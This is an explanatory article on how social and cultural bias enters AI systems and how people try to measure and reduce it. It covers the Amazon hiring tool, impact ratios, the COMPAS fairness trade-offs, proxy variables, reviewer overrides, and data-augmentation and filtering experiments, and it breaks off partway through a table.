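# Removing social and cultural bias from AI systems through human intervention

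## What social and cultural bias in AI is, and where people can intervene

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sort job applications, rank search results, write text and draw pictures. Most use machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The adjusted program is called a model. People make the examples, such as old résumés, captioned photographs, web pages or ratings of earlier answers, and the examples reflect their makers' habits and prejudices.

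An AI system has a social bias when it systematically treats or portrays people differently by gender, race or another social group, in a way people judge unfair. It has a cultural bias when it tends to treat one culture's values, facts or customs as the default. Human intervention is anything people do to find or correct either bias, from choosing the training examples to overruling the system's recommendation.

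### Error, unfairness and two kinds of harm

In statistics, bias is a consistent error in one direction. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased in this sense, but its error isn't unfair to anyone. *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches* (Hashky and Ragan, 2026) quotes a machine learning definition of bias as any basis for choosing one generalization over another, other than consistency with the training examples. A model needs some bias of this kind to handle cases that weren't in its training data.

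A model can be free of statistical bias and still be socially biased. Suppose the managers of a company promoted fewer women than men out of prejudice. A model that predicted those promotions perfectly would have no statistical bias, but it would reproduce the managers' prejudice. Hashky and Ragan therefore include the word "unfair" alongside "systematic" in their definition of bias in AI. Somebody has to decide which differences are unfair, because no calculation can determine that.

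The harm takes two forms. Harm by allocation concerns who gets things such as jobs, loans and places on courses. Harm by portrayal concerns how people are shown, for instance who appears in the picture when a user asks for a boss. Bano and Zowghi (2026), researchers at Australia's science agency CSIRO, tested how OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot represented software engineers in a simulated recruitment exercise, using 300 candidate profiles for four job roles. Both models favoured male profiles in their recommendations, especially for senior posts. The images they generated of the preferred candidates leaned towards younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned engineers. The recommendations would cause harm by allocation if an employer followed them, while the images could cause harm by portrayal even if no one was hiring. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4, so the result illustrates the problem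 but does not measure bias in current models.

On cultural bias, Bano and Zowghi observe that systems working across many languages often still reproduce mainly Western values and assumptions. For example, someone who asks in Tamil for help planning a wedding might get back, in faultless Tamil, a schedule with a white dress, bridesmaids and a best man's speech. Comparing results for men and women would not detect this assumption that the wedding is Western.

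### One hiring tool from first idea to daily use

The best-known case of social bias in a hiring system is an Amazon recruiting tool that never became a product. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to score job applicants from one to five stars. One person close to the project said the dream was to feed in 100 résumés and hire the top five. The report relies on five anonymous sources, and Amazon declined to comment on the tool's problems. The case is still useful for following a system through its life, because something went wrong, or could have, at nearly every stage.

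**Problem choice.** Before any data exist, someone decides what the system should look for. Amazon wanted to find top talent automatically and used past résumés as the guide. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues that searching for résumés like the old ones is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. A manager could have changed the target or dropped the idea at this point. Outsiders can also intervene. Hashky and Ragan describe a project by Suresh and colleagues on data about feminicide, the killing of women because they are women, in which activists helped to design the datasets and to question whom the definition left out.

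**Data collection.** Amazon's models learned from résumés sent to the company over ten years, most of them from men. They gave lower scores to résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two all-women's colleges. People can address bias at this stage by curating the data, which means choosing, adding, removing, rewriting or reweighting examples. If 900 of 1,000 résumés came from men, an engineer could count each woman's résumé nine times to give the two groups equal weight. But reweighting doesn't change what each record contains, so if earlier recruiters had marked women down, their low ratings would also count nine times.

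**Labelling.** Many systems learn from labels, such as whether a comment is abusive or a job candidate is strong. Dastin's sources did not explain how Amazon's models defined a good candidate, but any such definition depends on a person's decision. In other cases, companies pay annotators to label data or rate a chatbot's answers, and the annotators' opinions affect the labels. The designer of the labelling task can intervene. Among the methods that Hashky and Ragan collect, Hube and colleagues added short messages asking annotators to consider how their peers would label an item, or how their own views might sway them. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues combined the judgements of dissimilar annotators to reduce political bias.

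During training, a model learns whatever patterns distinguish the examples, including unwanted ones. Amazon's team built 500 models and taught each to recognize some 50,000 terms from past résumés. The models learned to give little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as writing common programming languages, since these did little to distinguish candidates. But they favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés. Such a feature is called a proxy because it indirectly reveals group membership. Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said this was no guarantee against other discriminatory ways of sorting people. Engineers can also alter the training itself, for example by pitting the model against a second one designed to detect unfairness in its outputs. Hashky and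 Ragan warn that such methods can reduce accuracy and require access to the model's inner workings, which a company using someone else's model may not have.

Testing can hide bias when it averages results across groups. If a test set has 90 men and 10 women, a tool that is right about every man and wrong about every woman scores 90 percent. Testers can break the results down by group and choose what to compare, such as the share of all people the tool selects from each group or the share of *qualified* people it selects. Bano and Zowghi add that a system can look fair by gender and fair by race and still disadvantage people with a particular combination of gender and race. Amazon had found the problem in its tool by 2015.

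**Deployment.** Someone then decides whether to release the system, where to set the cut-off score and who is responsible for the results. Amazon had disbanded the team behind its hiring tool by early 2017. Ending the project was the most thorough correction available, but bias was only part of the reason, because the tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random.

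The last stage where people can intervene is use, when a recruiter sees the system's ranking. Human review means that a person checks an AI recommendation and may override it before it takes effect. According to Dastin's sources, Amazon's recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. A reviewer may correct a bad ranking, or may accept it because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The case explains how bias gets into a system, but Dastin does not report how many women lost interviews, so we can't tell from it how much harm the bias did.

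### Putting a number on the difference

To know whether an intervention worked, people need to measure bias before and after it. In hiring, the usual starting point is the selection rate, the share of a group's members whom the process chooses or recommends. *The Rules of the City of New York* give an example in which 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview, so their selection rate is 40 percent. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

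Say that 100 men and 100 women apply, and that 50 men and 40 women advance:

- selection rate for men: 50 / 100 = 0.50
- selection rate for women: 40 / 100 = 0.40
- impact ratio for women: 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), federal agencies generally regard a rate "less than" four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and a rate "greater than" four-fifths as no such evidence. The ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, so neither phrase applies. If one fewer woman had advanced, the ratio would be 0.78 and the rule would flag it.

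That sensitivity is much greater with small numbers. If 5 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women advance, the ratio is again 0.8, but one more woman makes it 1.0 and one fewer makes it 0.6. Under the EEOC guidelines, a large gap may therefore not count if it rests on few people and could be due to chance. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it matters both statistically and in practice. For example, if 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women advance, the ratio is 0.84, which is above the 0.8 threshold, but chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of 800 people. The rule may not last, because the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines that contain it, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The underlying federal statute remains in force, as the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains.

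The impact ratio doesn't measure how well a tool selects people, and that matters more here than the ratio's legal future. A tool that selected people at random would have an impact ratio close to 1 in any large pool, but it would be useless. A better ratio after an intervention is therefore an improvement only if someone has also checked that the people selected can do the job. The ratio also measures only allocation, so it can't be used to assess who appears in the pictures.

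### The argument for putting people in charge

Advocates of human intervention argue that software cannot remove its own bias. In *The Human Factor Is Essential to Eliminating Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the London policy institute Chatham House, Isele (2018) argues that words carry old prejudices in their associations with other words and with images, so an automated system that works through language cannot judge those prejudices. Publishing the code or explaining the algorithm does not solve this, because transparency is of little value until a person looks inside the system and asks whether the data are fair.

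Isele wants a team mixed by race, gender, culture, education, age and class, not just technical experts, to question every stage, from the input data to the predictions. Its members need to know how to ask questions, but not the answers. Developers would then clean the training data, run simulations and tune their algorithms in response. Isele calls this a "human audit", and thinks being free to correct a bias is even more important than having the chance to find it. One of the essay's examples is a harm by portrayal that people can notice without statistics: Siri and Alexa, the assistants that handled simple requests, had female voices, while the problem-solvers Watson and Einstein had male ones.

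A weakness of the argument is that the auditors learned the same language as the machine, so they may share its biases. Isele's answer is to use a mixture of people, so that one member will see what another misses. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't test it. Amazon's experience also raises doubts about the argument. People there found the bias, had the power to correct it, and edited the programs, but still could not be sure that the models would not sort candidates unfairly in some other way. Human scrutiny may well be necessary, but the slogan tends to blur the difference between necessary and sufficient.

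### Who does the intervening

Hashky and Ragan searched seven computing conferences from 2018 to 2024, found 833 records and kept 100 papers that proposed a way of reducing bias. Of these, 72 offered algorithms, 16 principles or design guidelines, 7 tools and simple techniques, and 5 step-by-step frameworks for organizations. Hashky and Ragan then asked whose effort each proposal would require, counting a paper under several roles if more than one applied.

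| Role | Papers (of 100) | Typical contribution |
|---|---|---|
| AI practitioners, such as data scientists and engineers | 97 | Defining the problem, curating data, choosing and adjusting algorithms |
| Policymakers | 16 | Setting rules for institutions and for annotators' working conditions |
| Annotators | 9 | Labelling data, sometimes with prompts to reflect on their own views |
| Domain experts | 5 | Helping to design datasets and clinical tools |
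| End users | 4 | Questioning or overriding a system's advice, as social workers may do |

The large gap between the first row and the rest reflects what researchers publish, not who reduces bias most. Half of the papers came from three machine learning conferences, where papers normally present algorithms. The review also counts work on robustness (steady performance on unfamiliar data), and ten papers used a standard collection of handwritten digits, which has no social groups in it. The papers often didn't state the roles, so Hashky and Ragan had to infer them from the method.

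They also grade how involved people are. Involvement is low when someone steps in once, say to rebalance a dataset, and the system then runs by itself. At the medium level, practitioners keep adjusting data, settings and measures during development. At the high level, people exercise judgement continuously by applying ethical guidelines, steering a model through an interactive tool, or reviewing its decisions and overriding the discriminatory ones. The grades measure effort and responsibility rather than results, because a single reweighting affects every later output, while applying a set of principles can take constant attention without changing anything.

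More human attention does not automatically reduce bias. Hashky and Ragan describe a paradox in which people both introduce bias, through their choices of problem, data and design, and relieve it. They cite work on hiring by Peng and colleagues, in which the decision-maker's gender and the share of men and women in the occupation affected decisions. When a biased person reviews a biased tool, the two biases may cancel out or add up.

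Only 2 of the 100 papers tested their proposal in the setting where people would use it. The review also left out papers that only detected or audited bias, so the evidence on whether intervention works has to come from other sources. Mathematical analysis can show what a correction could achieve under stated assumptions. Experiments on training data isolate the effect of changing the examples, and surveys and rating studies can show whose judgement a model matches. Tests of finished models can show whether further training or a plain instruction changes the answers, at least on the questions tested. Experiments with people can show whether reviewers catch a biased recommendation, but records from recruiters, child welfare agencies and courts are needed to show whether they do so in their ordinary work. Audits measure the gap that remains in a deployed system. Case reports of awareness campaigns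 can document what the campaigners did and who responded, but not whether any system became fairer.

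## What theory says a human correction can achieve

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend, was biased against Black people. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, it had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the program's developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of Black and white defendants who received it did reoffend. Both sets of figures were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used one line of algebra to explain how they could be.

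### Fairness measures that cannot all hold

The algebra links four quantities, each of which an evaluator can calculate separately for each group:

- p, the base rate: the share of the group who really have the outcome, here reoffending
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of flagged people who really have the outcome
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags anyway
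- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of people with the outcome whom the tool misses

For any group and any yes-or-no prediction,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, and a group of 1,000 people has a base rate of 0.5. The tool flags 400 of the 500 people who will reoffend. Since 80 percent of its flags are correct, it must also flag 100 of the 500 who will not reoffend, which gives an FPR of 0.20. In a second group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.2, the tool correctly flags 160 of the 200 people who will reoffend and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800, which gives an FPR of 0.05. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders, but people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in the first group.

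Suppose an official decides that this is unfair and has the tool flag more people in the second group until that group's FPR is also 0.20. The tool now flags 160 people in the group wrongly and 160 correctly. Equalizing the FPRs has created a new gap, because a flag is right only half the time in the second group but 80 percent of the time in the first.

In the Florida records that Chouldechova analysed, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, a tool with equal PPVs and equal FNRs would have an FPR about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, which widens the difference. Much of the disparity ProPublica found therefore follows from the base rates. But if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, base rates measured by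 arrests are already biased, and the formula carries that bias into the FPRs.

The impact ratio can conflict with these measures too. In the example with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the tool originally flags 500 people in one group and 200 in the other. If a flag meant a job interview rather than a high-risk label, the ratio would be 0.4, half the four-fifths threshold, even though the tool is equally reliable for both groups.

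Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about three fairness conditions for scores that estimate a probability. The first is that scores mean the same in each group, so that about 30 percent of the people with a score of 30 percent have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score whichever group they belong to, and the third is that the same holds for people who don't have it. All three conditions can hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. The proof makes no assumption about how anyone arrives at the scores, so the conflict remains whether a person or a computer program assigns them.

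Base rates have to be equal in the world, not just in the data. An engineer can resample old hiring records until they show the same success rate for men and women. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues in which such resampling appeared to achieve parity by the usual measures. A disparity of about 10 percent remained when they used data from audit studies, which test how employers treat comparable applicants.

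In practice the conflict is often milder than the theorem suggests, because few people insist on exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed a small margin between groups and, in tests on five real datasets, found many models that came close to equalizing PPV, FPR and FNR together. Suppose two groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, PPVs of 0.82 and 0.80, and FNRs of 0.22 and 0.20. The formula gives FPRs of 0.17 and 0.13, so the groups differ by no more than about four points on any of the three measures. Coming this close is much harder when the base rates are as far apart as 0.5 and 0.2. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets that support the same conclusion as Bell's. The conflict may also disappear when the tool predicts an amount, such as a salary, instead of a yes or no, although *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic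 Fairness* (2026) identifies conditions under which it returns.

Someone still has to decide whether a margin of four percentage points is small. If each group has 10,000 people who would not reoffend, that margin means wrongly flagging about 400 more people in one group than in the other.

Someone also has to decide which measure matters most, which depends on what happens to the people the tool flags. Bell and colleagues give the example of a school that predicts which pupils will fail ninth grade so it can offer them tutoring. A pupil the tool misses goes without help, while one it wrongly flags gets some unnecessary lessons, so the school should care a good deal about the FNR. The FPR matters much more when a flag can keep someone in jail.

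Checking every available measure won't settle the choice either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if the data for two groups differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of fairness tests and still fail another one. This is a worst case, and the failed test may concern a difference that nobody minds. On the COMPAS data, the difference that remained after two tests, chosen mathematically to catch as much as possible, was too small to measure. Still, nobody can certify a system as fair in general. An auditor can say only which tests it passed, and a person has to defend the choice of tests.

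### Why deleting the gender field does not delete gender

Removing the gender column from the data isn't enough to correct gender bias, as the following example with invented numbers shows. A company has records of 100 men and 100 women who applied for a job and were equally suited to it. Out of prejudice, its managers hired 60 of the men and 30 of the women. The résumés also mention a sport. Ninety of the men play football and 10 play netball, while 20 of the women play football and 80 play netball. Sport is irrelevant to the job, and the managers ignored it.

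An engineer deletes the gender column and trains a model to predict who gets hired. In the records, the managers hired 60 of the 110 footballers (54 men and 6 women), or 55 percent, and 30 of the 90 netball players (6 men and 24 women), or 33 percent. The model therefore scores footballers higher. If the company interviews everyone whose predicted chance is above one half, it will select 90 men and 20 women from an identical new pool of applicants. The impact ratio is 0.22, compared with 0.50 for the managers. Deleting the column helped somewhat, since a model with it would have picked every man and no woman. But the result is still more lopsided than the prejudiced managers' decisions, because the cut-off turns a difference in odds into a yes or no.

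The engineer could also delete sport, first names, schools, career breaks and many other proxies. A Fortune (2019) commentary makes the same point about race and predictions of crime, where neighbourhood, family background and schooling would all act as proxies. Deleting every proxy would make the tool useless. Smola and Smola proved that if base rates differ between two groups, and the remaining data look the same for both, overall and among people with the same outcome, then the data cannot predict the outcome at all.

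Keeping the field can sometimes help reduce bias. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) imagine a college that relies on letters of recommendation from teachers who write weaker ones for Black pupils. An algorithm with access to race can detect that these pupils later earn better grades than their letters suggest, and can raise its predictions to match. Without that information, it would not correct for the weaker letters. The method needs an outcome that the original prejudice did not shape, such as the later grades. The company in the football example has no such outcome in its records, only its managers' decisions. Antidiscrimination law may also be an obstacle, because it often aims to stop decision-makers from considering race, though Kleinberg and colleagues say the law on this use is not entirely clear.

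Hiding gender from the program can also backfire when a person makes the final decision. A reviewer might believe that men average 70 on a test and women 50, when both average 60. If the program shows only a combined average of 60, that matches what the reviewer expected overall and gives them no reason to change their mind. Separate averages of 60 for men and women would contradict the belief. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, derived this effect in a formal model and then tested it in a laboratory. Participants estimated people's maths scores from their age, gender and education, with the help of the average score of similar test-takers. When the average combined men and women, participants rated women lower on average, although women had done better. When they saw separate averages, the difference was indistinguishable from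 zero.

Gillis and colleagues call these results preliminary. Participants misjudged how education and age related to the scores of each gender, but didn't seem to mark women down against men with the same profile. The experiment is still a reason to test the program and its user together, because a correction that looks right for the program alone can leave the user's mistake in place.

### When a smaller gap proves little

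If the gap between men and women shrinks after reviewers start checking an AI tool's recommendations, the reviewers may have spotted the bias, but careless overrides can also shrink the gap.

In another invented example, a tool screens 100 men and 100 women, and 50 in each group are qualified. It selects 60 men, including all 50 who are qualified, and 40 women, all of them qualified. It makes 20 errors by selecting 10 unqualified men and rejecting 10 qualified women. One kind of reviewer pays no attention and reverses decisions at random, while another looks closely and corrects half of the errors in each group. The table gives the average result for the random reviewer.

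| Who decides | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool alone | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Reviewer who reverses a random fifth of decisions | 56 | 44 | 0.79 | 52 |
| Reviewer who reverses a random quarter | 55 | 45 | 0.82 | 60 |
| Reviewer who corrects half the true errors | 55 | 45 | 0.82 | 10 |

Random reversal shrinks the gap because the tool selected more men than women. Reversing a fifth of the decisions removes 12 of the 60 selected men and adds 8 of the 40 rejected ones, a net loss of 4. Among the women, it removes 8 and adds 12, a net gain of 4. Errors rise because most of the tool's decisions were right. Of the 40 decisions this reviewer reverses, on average only 4 were mistakes.

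The last two reviewers cannot be told apart by selection rates alone. Both select 55 men and 45 women, which brings the tool above the four-fifths threshold, but one makes six times as many errors as the other. The random reversals also do not help the women whom the tool had treated unfairly. When the reviewer reverses a fifth of the decisions, the number of qualified women who are not selected rises from 10 to 16, and the extra places go to unqualified women.

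Some proposals for fairer algorithms also rely on chance. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) showed that any algorithm that keeps its probability estimates accurate for each group while equalizing one type of error does no better than an existing algorithm with a percentage of its predictions randomized. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) objects to this approach. If a tool makes more errors for group A than for group B, randomizing some of group B's results equalizes the error rates by making group B's results worse, while group A's stay the same.

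To distinguish good reviewing from noise, an evaluator needs to know which people were qualified, from a source other than the tool or the reviewer. A log of overrides helps by showing whether reviewers changed wrong decisions more often than right ones. Employers seldom have the full information, since they find out how well people work only if they hire them. Monitoring the impact ratio is an easy substitute, but Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) warn in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* that some practitioners have turned the four-fifths rule from a guideline into a target, which they enforce strictly while sometimes neglecting other kinds of bias.

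### Whether programs are easier to fix than people

Mullainathan (2019), an economist who has measured bias in both people and programs, makes the case for working on the program rather than on the people around it. His New York Times column, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, compares two studies that he co-authored. In the first, he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers fictitious résumés and gave half of them distinctively Black names. Résumés with white names received 50 percent more calls for interviews. The study took months of covert work, with faxes and voicemail accounts, and the researchers still couldn't say which firms were at fault.

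The other study examined an algorithm that US health systems used to decide which patients needed extra help. It had affected roughly 100 million people. Its designers had measured sickness by health spending, and because society spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting this would more than double the number of Black patients who got extra help. Finding the bias was routine statistical work because the researchers could see what the algorithm would do with hundreds of thousands of patients. Both they and the manufacturer built prototypes of a corrected version. Mullainathan contrasts this with training people to overcome unconscious bias, which appears to have a modest effect at best.

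Kleinberg and colleagues make the same argument for lawyers in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. Managers accused of discrimination may lie about their reasons or not know them. An investigator can test an algorithm by changing one detail of an application and seeing whether the result changes, and can also find out what outcome the designers told it to predict and what data they gave it. Greater accuracy may itself help disadvantaged groups. Kleinberg and colleagues report that an algorithm that ranked New York defendants by risk could in principle have allowed judges to jail 42 percent fewer people before trial with no increase in crime, and that Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten jail inmates, would have gained most.

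All of this depends on access to the algorithm and its data. Kleinberg and colleagues want a legal duty to store the training data and other components and make them available for examination. They warn that without safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Mullainathan wants a well-funded regulator with trained auditors, and wrote that the United States did not have "proper regulation" of this kind. An algorithm is easier to test than a manager, but how easy it is to repair depends on where the bias comes from. The health algorithm was a favourable case because its bias came from one identifiable choice, the use of spending as a measure of sickness. Amazon's engineers had full access to their hiring tool and still could not be sure that they had fixed it.

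Kleinberg and colleagues point out that letting a recruiter override the algorithm brings the ambiguity of human judgement back into the process. An investigator can see when the overrides happened, but has to ask the recruiter why, and may get no better an answer than from any other manager.

### Whether to build the system at all

*The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 essay by Powles and Nissenbaum, objects to the whole effort to correct bias in AI. It argues that bias is a social problem, and that treating it as a computational one hides its causes. A successful correction can also do harm. If a facial recognition system works badly on women of colour, adding more of their faces to the training data will make it more accurate but also make these women easier to watch. The essay's most urgent objection is that the effort to fix bias distracts people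 from asking whether anyone should build the system. A company that admits to bias and promises to reduce it can present each improvement as a victory while the spread of automation goes unquestioned. *Is solving bias in artificial intelligence distracting us from the real issues*, a blog post by the company cApStAn, relays the essay's proposal for accountability mechanisms that are outside the companies, open to citizens, and able to stop a system that does too much harm to society.

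Amazon's hiring tool is evidence for part of this, because it chose candidates so badly that it would not have been worth keeping even without its gender bias.

Abebe and colleagues accept much of the criticism but reply that measuring bias can also lead people to reject a system. When Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial facial analysis worked much worse on women and on people with darker skin, Microsoft and IBM responded by reporting better accuracy, the response Powles and Nissenbaum feared. But further research and campaigning followed, and several US cities banned police from using facial recognition. Technical experts can also say when a task is impossible. US immigration authorities planned an algorithm to predict whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society". Computing scholars told them that no computational method could assess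 this reliably, and the authorities later abandoned the plan.

Abebe and colleagues concede that such criticism can backfire, since people may respond to a complaint that a tool is inaccurate by making it accurate. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), a study of a predictive policing tool, found that people used the same kind of evidence to support different diagnoses and remedies, depending on their worldviews. One person may conclude that the tool should be adjusted, and another that it should be scrapped.

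A second reply concerns what happens if nobody builds the system. A hospital with limited places on a care programme has to choose patients somehow, and if it doesn't use an algorithm, staff will choose them. In Communications of the ACM's *Keeping Algorithms Fair*, Mullainathan says that a biased algorithm should make us worry even more about human decision-making. This is a good reply for decisions that someone must make anyway, such as whom to treat or hire. It is much weaker for mass facial recognition, because without the software nobody would be identifying every passer-by.

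## Experiments that change the training data

The first place to reduce an AI system's bias is in the examples it learns from. Researchers have swapped the gendered words in text, filtered out harmful passages, given some examples more weight than others, and collected new examples. Most of the experiments on text concern gender and use language models, which learn to predict words from large amounts of writing.

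### Swapping the gendered words

Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of training sentences with the gender terms swapped. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) applied it to news articles in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*. In one of their sentences, which shows how the method works and how it goes wrong, a man points to "his treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner" and tells the writer to "give this guy some tips".

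1. A program picks out the sentence because it contains a common first name and one of 60 listed occupations, in this case "secretary". (A treasury secretary is a government minister rather than an office secretary, but the program only matches words.)
2. The program replaces each gendered term with its counterpart. "He" becomes "she", "his" becomes "her", "Timothy" becomes "Cynthia" and "guy" becomes "feminine".
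3. In the finished copy, a woman points to "her treasury secretary, Cynthia Geithner" and tells the writer to "give this feminine some tips".
4. Few news sentences contain both a listed name and a listed occupation, so the program makes further copies with other pairs of names. Michael Geithner and Jennifer Geithner now hold the office too.
5. The model trains on originals and copies together. The program hides some of the words, and the model adjusts itself to predict them.

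The method makes gender useless as a clue. Suppose "engineer" appears with "he" in 80 sentences and with "she" in 20. After the program adds the gender-swapped copies, there are 100 of each, so a model filling in a hidden pronoun gains no accuracy by favoring "he".

The model learns bad grammar and a false fact from the Geithner copy, because "this feminine" isn't English and no Cynthia Geithner ever ran the Treasury. "Her" sometimes corresponds to "his" and sometimes to "him", and changing "she" to "he" in "she gave birth in March" produces a statement that is untrue of nearly all men. In Spanish, the program would also have to change articles and adjectives.

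Hossain and colleagues continued the training of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, on between 6,000 and 7,000 such sentences for each type of gender term. They then had it complete 51 test sentences, such as "___ dreams of being a good engineer", for each of the 60 occupations. Their bias score is

average over occupations of | average over sentences of log₂ (P(he) / P(she)) |

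where P is the probability the model gives to each word. If a model always thinks "he" four times as likely as "she" for engineers, engineers contribute 2 to the average, because log₂ 4 = 2. If it thinks "she" twice as likely for nurses, nurses contribute 1. A score of 0 means no lean either way for any occupation, although a model could also score 0 by strongly favouring "he" in half of the sentences and "she" in the other half.

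The smaller version of BERT scored 1.27 before the extra training and 0.08 afterwards, which means the typical gap between the two pronouns fell from a factor of 2.4 to 1.06. The score for "his" and "her" fell from 2.51 to 0.36, and the score for men's and women's names from 1.37 to 0.44. The extra training seemed to do little harm to the model's performance. On a test of telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, the model was right 92.3 percent of the time before and between 92.1 and 92.4 percent afterwards.

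These reductions are very large, but the test was easy. The model had just trained on sentences about the same 60 occupations, so we can't tell from the scores whether the reductions would extend to other occupations. Sorting film reviews is also a weak check on language ability, because a model can recognize a negative review without being good at predicting words.

In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) used harder tests, found a drawback, and tried to avoid it. After swapping the words, they used a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to rewrite each sentence more naturally and with more context. They then estimated how uncertain the model they wanted to correct was about each rewritten sentence by collecting several paraphrases, grouping those with the same meaning, and checking whether the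 probability was concentrated on one meaning or spread over many. They dropped the most uncertain 30 percent of sentences and trained on the rest.

The bias scores come from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two standard collections of test sentences. Each score is the percentage of cases in which the model rates a stereotypical sentence as more likely than one that contradicts the stereotype, so 50 means no tendency either way. The language score is the percentage of cases in which the model rates a meaningful sentence as more likely than a meaningless one, and higher is better. GPT-2 is a 2019 OpenAI model that continues a text.

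| Model and training | StereoSet bias (ideal 50) | CrowS-Pairs bias (ideal 50) | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untreated | 59.95 | 58.01 | 79.87 |
| BERT, plain swapping | 58.55 | 54.96 | 68.41 |
| BERT, rewritten and filtered swaps | 57.75 | 53.43 | 78.67 |
| GPT-2, untreated | 63.17 | 51.52 | 77.46 |
| GPT-2, plain swapping | 57.34 | 50.01 | 69.61 |
| GPT-2, rewritten and filtered swaps | 56.13 | 50.76 | 75.25 |

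Plain swapping lowered BERT's language ability by more than 11 points and removed only about a seventh of its excess over 50 on StereoSet. The new method removed a little over a fifth of the excess and lowered language ability by about one point. It removed about half of the excess on GPT-2. Hossain and colleagues' score for BERT had fallen by 94 percent after plain swapping. Most of that difference probably comes from the tests, since StereoSet covers stereotypes that the swapped sentences may never have included.

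The model that rewrites the sentences, the instruction-following version of Llama3-8B, may introduce bias of its own. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured its gender score on StereoSet as 68, which makes it more biased by this measure than either of the models it is helping to correct. Parihar and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including the amount of computing required and the restriction to two genders. They also suspect that dropping the uncertain sentences may remove some complex and useful ones.

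### Filtering out harmful text

Developers filter the web pages they train on to remove abuse, pornography and junk. This ought to reduce social bias too, since a model that never reads slurs has less chance to learn them. The usual filters work as follows:

- A blocklist deletes any passage that contains a banned word, whatever the context.
- A toxicity classifier is a small model that estimates how likely a passage is to be abusive. It learns from comments that annotators have labelled, and the developer deletes whatever scores above a threshold.
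- A quality classifier compares each page with a set of pages that the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia articles, and deletes those that look too different.

A blocklist matches words regardless of context, so it can remove discussions of an insult along with the insult itself, and sex education along with pornography. In 2021 Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a large collection of web text filtered with a list of mostly sexual words. They found that such lists remove non-pornographic writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers, along with harmless mentions of body parts and identities, according to *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026). In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran a second list, meant to catch racist and misogynist language, on ordinary web pages and found that the phrase "married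 to" was among its five most frequent matches.

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how often seven filters delete mentions of men and women. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and identified the people named in them who also appear in Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. They sorted these people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a group that includes ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that four of the filters removed.

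| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of mostly sexual words | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
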